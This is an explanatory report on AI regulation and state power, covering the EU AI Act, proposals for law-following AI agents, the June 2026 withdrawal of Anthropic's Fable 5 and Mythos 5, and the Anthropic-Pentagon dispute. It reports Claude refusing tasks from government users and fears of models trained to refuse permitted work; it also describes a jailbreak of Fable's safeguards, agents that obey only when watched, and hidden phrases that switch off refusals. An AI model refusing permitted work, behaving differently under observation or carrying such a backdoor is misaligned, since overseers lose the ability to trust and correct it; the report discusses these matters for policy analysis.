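The European Union has put some limits on governments into the same law that regulates AI companies. Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain uses of AI, and most of its bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 5*. Three of them matter particularly to people who fear state power:

- **Social scoring.** Nobody may score people on their behaviour or character if this leads to disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated part of life.
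- **Crime prediction.** Authorities may not use AI to predict that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits.
- **Live facial recognition.** Police may not use AI to identify people in public places in real time, except for a few listed purposes.

The Commission's first proposal had fewer bans than the final law. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) credits data protection bodies and campaign groups such as AlgorithmWatch and EDRi with an important role in protecting fundamental rights during the negotiations. Acemoglu and Robinson expect a society to restrain its state in roughly this way.

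The exceptions are considerable. WilmerHale's *Prohibited AI Practices* (2024) explains that police may still use AI to support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if they already have objective, verifiable facts. They may also use live facial recognition to look for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Under the conditions reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, a court or independent authority must normally approve each use beforehand, and the police must assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system. In an urgent case they can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours, and if it is refused they must stop and delete the data.

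Article 2 contains a much larger exception, which exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Act would therefore do little to stop an intelligence service from analysing a whole population's messages. Other European law still applies to such a service. In 2021, for example, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain's bulk interception system had violated the right to privacy.

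Some of the police rules are based on the data protection article of the EU treaties, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. Ireland and Denmark have opt-outs from part of those rules. Each member state also decides to what extent its public authorities can be fined.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) reports that the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were postponed to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products to 2 August 2028. The stand-alone group includes many systems for policing, border control, courts and public benefits, so some of the Act's main duties on governments do not apply yet. Two new bans took effect on 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of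 people without their consent, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's regulator.

The new bans restrict companies and users more than governments, but the way the EU adopted them answers part of Londoño's complaint. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) acknowledges that they interfere with freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business, and explains why lawmakers consider them proportionate, so a court can examine that reasoning. Under the AI Act, officials who act against a developer of general-purpose models must also state their grounds, tell it how to appeal and normally hear it first.

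### AI agents that refuse unlawful orders

European law limits what officials may do with AI. Some American lawyers also want the AI itself to refuse when officials ask it to break the law. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) contrast "law-following AIs" with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to whoever directs them and do not fear punishment.

They borrow an example from Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent in *Trump v. United States* (2024), in which a president orders the Navy's SEAL Team Six to assassinate a political rival. Human soldiers have a legal duty to refuse and could go to prison if they obeyed, but an AI henchman could not be imprisoned. Quieter abuses might be harder to detect. For example, AI agents at the tax authority could pick the president's opponents for audits without leaving any record of a decision that a victim could challenge.

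Their proposal has three parts:

1. The law would treat AI agents as "legal actors", which have legal duties but do not necessarily have any rights.
2. Developers would train agents for high-stakes government work to refuse actions that violate a core set of laws, including constitutional and criminal law.
3. Congress would fund such agents only on condition that the government first proved, by a specified method of evaluation, that they follow the law.

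The proposal focuses on the government's most coercive domestic powers, such as surveillance, prosecution and imprisonment. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan are less concerned about private users, because prosecutors and victims can usually take them to court afterwards. Legal immunities often protect the government from such claims, so they want AI systems to refuse before the harm occurs.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea at greater length and bases it partly on the law of agency, under which an employee who breaks the law for an employer remains responsible. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical evaluation, emphasises that this foundation is deliberately orthodox. LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* adds that law is a more practical guide for AI than morality, because law comes from a small set of authoritative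 sources and courts can settle disputes about it.

Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an AI agent will obey the law. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan ask how testers could tell whether an agent follows the law only while they are watching, or whether someone has built in a secret phrase that switches off its refusals. They also leave open how an agent should act when the law is unclear. If it had to accept the administration's own reading, a cooperative government lawyer could turn an unlawful order into a lawful one. But if Congress allowed the agent to reject that reading, the Supreme Court might decide that Congress had intruded on the president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch.

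Even perfect obedience to the law would leave gaps. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that an action that is harmless when a person does it can be harmful when AI does it at enormous speed or scale. For example, the law lets a police officer read a stranger's public posts, so a law-following AI agent could read everyone's. Amodei's proposal to stop the government from buying its way around privacy protections addresses a gap of this kind, which Congress would have to close with a new law.

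The other gap is that laws can be unjust. A reader of *Law-Following AI 3*, an online post, objected that a law-following AI in the 1940s would have handed Jews over to the Nazis because the law required it. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan accept that the law is an incomplete moral guide and that AI should probably have some ethical constraints as well, but they do not want to rely on those heavily because people disagree about whose ethics to use.

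### Governments that ignore the law

Most of these proposals depend on a government that obeys its courts. China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 lets state bodies collect only the data they need for their legal duties. But Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, so this limit does little to protect a dissident from the security ministry. Sania, Ziosi and Barez, three policy researchers, call accountability processes without meaningful enforcement "symbolic safeguards". *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* (Bernard, 2026) describes how they used this as one of six criteria for studying surveillance, policing and information systems in democracies and authoritarian states.

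A law-following AI agent would refuse illegal orders without waiting for a judge, but a government that has the weights can train the refusals away. It could do this with a downloaded open model, and Congress's funding condition would not stop an administration willing to break the law.

Public rules still have some value against a government like that, because other officials, journalists and voters can see when officials break them. Nobody outside the government can tell whether officials have broken an unpublished framework. Dividing control also helps, since more people have to go along with an abuse. Neither protection works if those people are too frightened or too loyal to object. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's view that liberty depends on a society that can organise against its rulers as well as on a constitution.

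### Making an improvised power permanent

Higgs's ratchet suggests a different objection. Officials improvised in June, and a later administration might have dropped the practice. If Congress instead passes a law letting the government block models, every future president will inherit that power, with the legitimacy of a congressional vote. An administration that wanted to punish a company could then cite that law as its authority.

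Refusing to legislate would not remove the government's power to block models. The June action relied on export controls, which Congress made permanent in 2018, so the next president will have that option either way. The greater danger is a statute that creates a testing system and leaves the older powers unchanged. Officials who could not justify blocking a model under the new law could still use an export control, as they did after an executive order that disclaimed licensing. To bind the government, Congress would have to restrict that use of export controls as well.

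An expiry date would help a little, but Congress can keep renewing a temporary law, as it did with early export controls. A more direct answer is to pass limits on the government without giving it new powers. Montana's Right to Compute Act restricts what state and local officials may do without creating a licensing office. Congress could similarly require the executive to publish its reasons and allow a prompt appeal whenever it takes a model off the market. This would address much of Londoño's complaint, but Amodei thinks the government also needs a clear power to stop a dangerous release.

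## Orders without published rules: the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced two AI models off the market without a licensing law, a hearing or any published standard for what makes a model too dangerous. The episode is the best available test of whether such discretion is easier to abuse than formal regulation. The evidence is hard to assess, though, because most of what outsiders know comes from Anthropic, from officials who were angry with it, or from anonymous people close to either side.

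### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the executive order on voluntary testing. The two share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected organisations a powerful model to defend their own software.

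Anthropic's relations with the government were already poor. The company was in court over the Pentagon's supply-chain designation, and Glasswing had caused a separate quarrel. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, to receive the earlier Mythos model. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China, and Anthropic cut off its access when the government asked. The National Security Agency was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

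On 11 June, during a call about another subject, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy told White House officials that his company's researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. The officials encouraged Jassy to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. He also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every company's frontier models.

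The next day, a Friday, officials demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving access to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own employees, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had shut down both models for everyone. Herrera and Nolan describe a 90-minute deadline that came before the letter, whereas the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply after receiving it.

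Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was publicly available again the following day.

### How an export law reached a chatbot

Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter on 16 June. Lawyers who wrote before then had to infer its legal basis from Anthropic's description. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* both guessed correctly that Commerce had relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Later analyses could work from the grounds that Lutnick actually cited. The government's route from the Act to a worldwide shutdown had five steps:

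1. Under the Act, Commerce can require licences for exports of technology with both civilian and military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security writes and applies the detailed regulations.
2. The bureau can write privately to a single company to tell it that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Such an "is informed" letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. Commerce has used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.
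3. Lutnick cited two grounds for the letter. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a power to require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.
4. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, the regulations treat this as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers call it a "deemed export". Permanent residents do not count as foreign for this purpose, but a researcher on a temporary visa does.
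5. The order treated using a model over the internet as a release of technology. A French engineer in Paris or San Francisco who typed a question into Fable would therefore receive an export.

The fifth step is the hardest to defend. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or source code. In a 2016 rule, the bureau explained that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the bureau also published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to let the bureau regulate remote access, which suggests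 that many legislators thought the bureau lacked that power.

Lutnick did not explain in the letter why access counts as a release, so any account of the government's reasoning on this point is still inference. The *Harvard Law Review* essay predicts that Commerce will argue that access lets foreign laboratories copy a model through distillation. But under the regulations, giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program is not a deemed export, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein suggested another theory, that an answer which helps someone build a cyberweapon could itself be controlled technology. That theory better fits the worry about hacking, but the order covered the models as a whole, not just dangerous answers.

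The order also went much further than the military intelligence rule, one of its grounds, which concerns a short list of countries. Lutnick required a licence for Canadians as well as Russians, and Mayer Brown called a requirement that broad unprecedented on these grounds. Applying the deemed-export rule at all was also unusually strict. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chips in the Biden administration, said in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that officials then generally exempted emerging technologies from the rule because of its effect on American businesses.

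A company that receives such a letter can apply for a licence. If Commerce refuses, the company can appeal inside the department, but that is unlikely to help when the secretary signed the original order. In court, it can use only the few arguments that the 2018 Act leaves open, such as that Commerce exceeded its powers. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", so Anthropic might have won. But a lawsuit can take months, and rivals were selling their own models in the meantime.

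Anthropic complied and negotiated, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued. The start-up, which has employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to cancel the order. It argued that the government had exceeded its authority under the 2018 Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Judges usually dismiss challenges to orders that no longer apply, but they make exceptions when the government could easily repeat its action. If officials can withdraw each order before a judge rules on it, the question of whether the Act allows such orders could stay open through several more shutdowns.

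### Whether the jailbreak was dangerous

David Sacks gave the government's side in public. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, officials told Politico that they had spent hours begging the company to work with them and used export controls as a last resort. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports another official's complaint that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway.

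Anthropic disputes almost all of this. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it said that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. It said the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known. A person close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had not refused to resolve the issue, and Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved Fable's release.

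Anthropic was a little less dismissive in its later post, acknowledging that in one case Fable also wrote code showing how someone could exploit a flaw. But when Anthropic tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, all of them could produce the same demonstration. If these results are right, keeping Fable from Chinese intelligence officers did not deny them any capability that the jailbreak had exposed.

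But Anthropic chose the tests and had a strong commercial reason to want this result. Officials may also have worried less about the particular code than about what else the same weakness might allow. Anthropic had been saying since April that models of this class were too dangerous for the general public without safeguards. When a trusted company then reported a hole in those safeguards, officials could reasonably want to know how large it was before millions of people started looking for it. Anthropic answered that thousands of hours of testing had not produced a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. It also warned that nobody can currently make a model immune to every jailbreak, so a demand for perfect safeguards would stop every company from releasing frontier models.

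The jailbreak does not fully explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which was never open to the public. Concern about foreign access explains this better. According to the White House, officials first threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that an organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. The person close to Anthropic said the company revoked that access without any such threat. Hoefer (2026) noted in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that reports linking the June order to this concern relied on a single source. Commerce may also have controlled the two models together because they are the same model with different safeguards.

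At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, said the order "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). He attributed the order to the government's own assessment of the risks, and said Commerce does that work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says researchers from the centre tested both Fable's original safeguards and the improved ones, and found both extraordinarily strong. These accounts are hard to reconcile, unless the government assessed something other than the safeguards or the testers changed their minds after 12 June.

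### What Anthropic promised

In his letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick mentioned "significant progress" and a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but did not elaborate. When he lifted the remaining controls, he wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). "Alignment" could mean the model's safeguards or almost anything else a government might want from a company.

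Anthropic's post is more specific. The company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests, and says it blocks the technique from the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding, so some programmers lost a little of what they were paying for. Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- to give officials early access to the most capable models and their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release
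- to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- to set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government testing
- to work towards a shared, voluntary standard for all frontier developers.

Some of this was work Anthropic was already doing, and the company had its own reasons for wanting stronger government testing. But it promised early access while an order was keeping its best products off the market. Under the executive order of 2 June, such access is supposed to be voluntary.

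Anthropic is also drafting a scale for scoring jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposed criteria are how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how hard it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first criterion. Officials would almost certainly have scored it higher, but with a shared scale the two sides could at least have argued about the same thing. The companies writing the scale will be subject to it, which is a good reason for someone else to set the score at which the government acts.

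### OpenAI's limited release

While Fable was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. Someone familiar with the matter said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the release with Lutnick, who wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved the model.

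OpenAI started a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June. Axios described the partners as government-approved, while OpenAI said only that it had shared their participation with the government. The company went along with the request but did not think such a process should become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users and cyber defenders. After more testing at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

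After reports that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light," a White House official denied it, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). This accurately described the executive order, but OpenAI had just watched the same government take a competitor's product off the market in an evening. The public record does not show what would have happened if Altman had declined, and he may not have known.

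### The warnings that followed

Kessler undercut the White House's denial about a week later, at the July hearing. Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next company to come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler answered that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model, and that any company thinking of skipping the voluntary process in the June order was now aware of them. A company that can expect an export control for skipping that process has little choice about taking part.

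Emil Michael, who is responsible for the Super Intelligence Force's dealings with AI companies, went further in October, when he agreed in an interview with The Information that export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). He cited past limits on exporting encryption and mentioned enforcement by the Justice Department as another option. He gave the example of Anthropic, which he said had refused to pull back a jailbroken model and was under export controls within two hours.

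In the interview, according to the South Korean broadcaster SBS, Michael compared companies that ask for regulation to drunk drivers who want somebody else to stop the car. That is a fair criticism of a company that calls its own product dangerous and sells it anyway. But Anthropic had asked for a public process with technical criteria. Michael was offering quick action whenever the government saw "a real issue", and he did not say how a company could tell in advance whether it had one.

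### Emergency, retaliation or licensing

The case for an emergency measure is that Commerce needed to act quickly. It had a credible warning from one of Anthropic's investors about a model with unusual hacking skills that had been public for only two days. Commerce acted within about a day and ended the controls once Anthropic had changed the safeguards. If the warning had been as serious as Sacks believed, waiting for a public consultation would have been foolish.

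The form of the order is harder to justify. As written, it restricted only foreign nationals, which left American criminals free to use the jailbreak. Everyone lost access only because Anthropic could not check users' nationalities. The order also kept the company's foreign researchers away from the model, and Rozenshtein pointed out that some of them might have been needed to fix the problem. A request to suspend Fable for a week while testers examined the jailbreak would have fit the stated concern much better. Officials say they asked for something like this and Anthropic refused.

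People who suspect retaliation have evidence beyond the timing. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that in August a federal judge ruled the Pentagon's earlier designation of Anthropic unlawful and a violation of the company's constitutional rights. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export control as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. Other officials told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed their concerns and enlisted a security expert whom they considered a "radical Democrat". A source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that an "attitude fix" might be enough if nobody could make the models proof against jailbreaks, though a company's attitude does not affect whether a spy can misuse its model.

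Sacks and the White House denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. The White House had led the effort to repair relations with Anthropic in the spring, and an administration seeking revenge could have kept the controls for much longer. The treatment of OpenAI is also evidence against retaliation. In mid-June the government reportedly had no plans to restrict similar models from other companies, but within two weeks it had asked OpenAI, whose chief executive sat beside Trump at the G7 summit, to hold back GPT-5.6. This was a request, whereas Anthropic had received an order, but GPT-5.6 was not yet public and OpenAI had cooperated from the start.

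Zvi Mowshowitz's *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable* quotes Dean Ball's first reaction, which was that he could not tell whether he was seeing a legal attack on one company or extreme hawkishness about security. Officials were probably sincerely alarmed by the jailbreak, but also less willing to give Anthropic the benefit of the doubt than they would have been with a company they liked. A court could not easily recognise that as retaliation, but it would still mean that a company's standing with officials affected whether it could sell its product.

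The evidence for licensing in practice is better and does not depend on anyone's motives. The June letter explicitly required a licence. OpenAI delayed a release at the government's request and let officials test the model before the public could use it. Kessler and Michael then both warned companies what might happen if they did not cooperate. The strongest evidence against licensing in practice is the White House's explicit statement that companies need no permission. That statement would be more convincing if a developer had ignored a request to wait and released a comparable model without consequences.

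### Twelve questions from Congress

Some of the missing evidence probably exists in government files. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick 12 questions about the order. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asks for much of what an outsider would need to choose between the explanations:

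| Evidence | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| A technical evaluation, completed before the order, showing that the jailbreak gave users more than rival models did | A justified emergency step |
| Results showing that officials tested other companies' models against the same standard | A consistent security policy, whether or not it was wise |
| Internal messages that discuss Anthropic's politics or the Pentagon dispute as reasons to act | Retaliation |
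| A record that officials approved Fable's release and learned nothing serious afterwards | Retaliation, or a careless reaction |
| Similar letters to other developers, or written conditions for releasing later models | Licensing in practice |

The members also asked whether Commerce gave Anthropic the facts behind its concern and a chance to fix the problem first. This is probably the most useful of the 12 questions, because the two sides give opposite accounts of the same few hours of phone calls. Emails and call notes from 12 June could show what officials asked Anthropic to do and whether it refused.

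The members also asked whether Commerce had followed the process of interagency review and public notice that the 2018 Act sets out for emerging technologies. Kessler has since answered in part, saying that the order had not gone through an interagency review and that "is informed" letters do not require one. Officials from the State, Defense and Energy departments take part in reviewing ordinary licence applications, so Commerce consulted fewer people before shutting down a model used around the world than it would before deciding on a licence for a single shipment.

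### Whether published rules would be safer

Lutnick issued the June order under a statute and published regulations. Neither contained a test for when an AI model becomes too dangerous to export, so he could choose one without revealing it. Brendan Carr's threats against broadcasters relied on a published standard, "the public interest", but that standard is just as easy to stretch. Preventing abuse therefore depends more on how precise a rule is than on whether the government calls it regulation.

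A precise rule has drawbacks too. Officials would have struggled to write one in advance for a type of model that hardly existed a few months earlier, and a bad one could have done lasting damage. A published rule requiring models to resist every jailbreak would have kept all frontier models off the market, and repealing it would have taken far longer than 18 days. Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

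Commerce could have been more open without being much slower. Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could publicly list the technical abilities that worry it, using a temporary category for new technologies. Every developer would then know roughly what was restricted. The government could keep the details of a jailbreak secret and still say which ability it was worried about and what would end the controls.

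Secrecy also makes abuse harder to notice. Months later, an outsider still cannot say with much confidence whether officials protected the country from a dangerous model or overreacted to a report about routine security work. An official who wanted to punish a company could have sent the same letter. Hoefer adds that individual enforcement decisions can add up to a rule that nobody wrote. After June, companies could guess that a model like Mythos needed the government's approval, but only from what had happened to Anthropic and OpenAI.

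On 4 November, Michael said the task force would set out all the laws that apply to American AI companies within a week or two, according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. He wanted to reassure the public before Congress wrote a law that "could kill the industry". A list of existing laws would help small developers who cannot afford many lawyers. But the export regulations were already public in June, and Anthropic could not have learned from them which jailbreak would make it lose the right to sell Fable.

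## Whether a company may refuse the government: Anthropic and the Pentagon

In June 2026 the government stopped Anthropic from selling two of its models. In an earlier dispute, the company had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude in two ways, and officials had tried to cut it off from government work. Anthropic's supporters think the refusal helped protect citizens from their own government, while its critics think a private company was trying to make decisions that belong to elected officials. Two federal courts have reviewed Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's response to the refusal and reached opposite results.

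### From a $200 million contract to a ban

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounted the history of the dispute in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic allowed military users to do things with Claude that other customers could not, including some offensive cyber operations. But it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision.

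Those two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what military users asked Claude, and it could not change or shut down a model the Pentagon had installed.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to its GenAI.mil platform and told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous killing. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law was not written with AI in mind. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

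Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

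About an hour before the deadline, Trump posted an order on social media telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this barred an airline that carried troops from using Claude to answer passengers' emails.

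Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March, under two procurement laws. The government's written case before Lin relied on a four-page memo dated 2 March by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract. In it, Michael called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". Two days later he emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

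### What rival companies agreed to

Hegseth told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon on the day of the ban, reportedly with a "safety layer". In an internal memo later leaked to The Information, Amodei called this layer "safety theater" and accused the Pentagon and OpenAI, a competitor that had just gained from Anthropic's loss, of lying about it.

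Lin's account of the evidence does not include OpenAI's contract, so it is unclear whether the safety layer can block a lawful military request. If it can, OpenAI has more practical control over the Pentagon than Anthropic's contract terms would have given Anthropic. If it can't, OpenAI may have accepted the uses that Anthropic refused. Under Hegseth's January policy, any company that has since signed an AI contract with the Pentagon has presumably agreed to "any lawful use".

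Because rivals were willing, the Pentagon could look elsewhere for a model to do what Claude's terms prohibited. This weakens the claims of both sides. Anthropic did not have much of a veto, and its refusal probably gave citizens little protection against surveillance.

### Two laws and two results

Both laws let the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive technology contracts more quickly than ordinary procurement rules allow. Congress passed the first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010 because it feared attacks on military systems through a global supply chain. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic had to challenge the first in a district court and the second in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

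| | § 3252 | § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | A person |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court and date | Judge Lin, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
| Does the definition cover Anthropic? | No | Yes, by 2 to 1 |
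| Was the designation retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |
| Did Anthropic get a fair process? | No | Yes |

Lin held that the 2010 law deals with covert acts such as hacking, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on its terms. The government had first warned that Anthropic might switch off or alter Claude during a military operation, but dropped that claim after Anthropic gave evidence that it had no access to installed models. The government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin replied that many software suppliers could try something similar, and that the Pentagon tests each new Claude model before using it.

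She also found that Hegseth had skipped safeguards that Congress and the Pentagon's own regulations require. The rules required him to consider less drastic measures, but he only asserted that none were available. The under secretary for intelligence was supposed to assess the risk, but Michael did it instead while he was still negotiating with Anthropic.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. Anthropic argued that "otherwise manipulate" should cover only malicious acts, like the sabotage mentioned just before it. The judges disagreed, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). They took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", as quoted in Anthropic's later petition, which is described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain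 label*. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

The wording explains much of the difference between the rulings, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the other law. But the judges also saw the facts differently. The majority noted that Claude had more than once refused tasks from government users (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Katsas concluded that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the contract allowed. Lin had considered one such refusal, in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial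 version, and found that Anthropic had promptly fixed the problem.

Both accounts can be true, because Anthropic's two contractual limits did not technically block any use, but the company trains its models to refuse some requests and could train a future model to refuse more. The majority's reading of the 2018 law still seems very broad, because every software company arranges and controls its own product. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics contractor would be a supply-chain risk if it refused to send employees into a war zone without enough protection.

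Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the 2018 law's definition of a supply-chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government" and said she saw no "evidence of maliciousness" by the company, Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports. Those remarks suggest she thinks the 2018 law requires bad intent, as Anthropic argued. On that reading, neither law would cover a supplier that openly insists on its terms.

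### Whether the Pentagon punished speech

The First Amendment bars officials from punishing a company for criticising them, even if they could lawfully have stopped doing business with it for another reason. Both courts agreed that Anthropic's public statements were protected speech and that the government had harmed the company, but they disagreed about whether the government had harmed it because of those statements.

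Lin relied heavily on the officials' own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and Trump had called it a "radical left, woke company". Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet the Pentagon had worked with Anthropic under the same two limits without recording any supply-chain concern, and had given it a Top Secret clearance. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of a critic. When she asked a government lawyer whether officials could cancel a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, the lawyer would not answer yes or no.

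The D.C. Circuit majority found "no causal connection" between Anthropic's speech and the designation. In the majority's view, the Pentagon acted because Anthropic had refused a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential. Hegseth's ultimatum is good evidence for this. He threatened the designation unless Anthropic accepted the term, and he did not ask Amodei to stop giving interviews.

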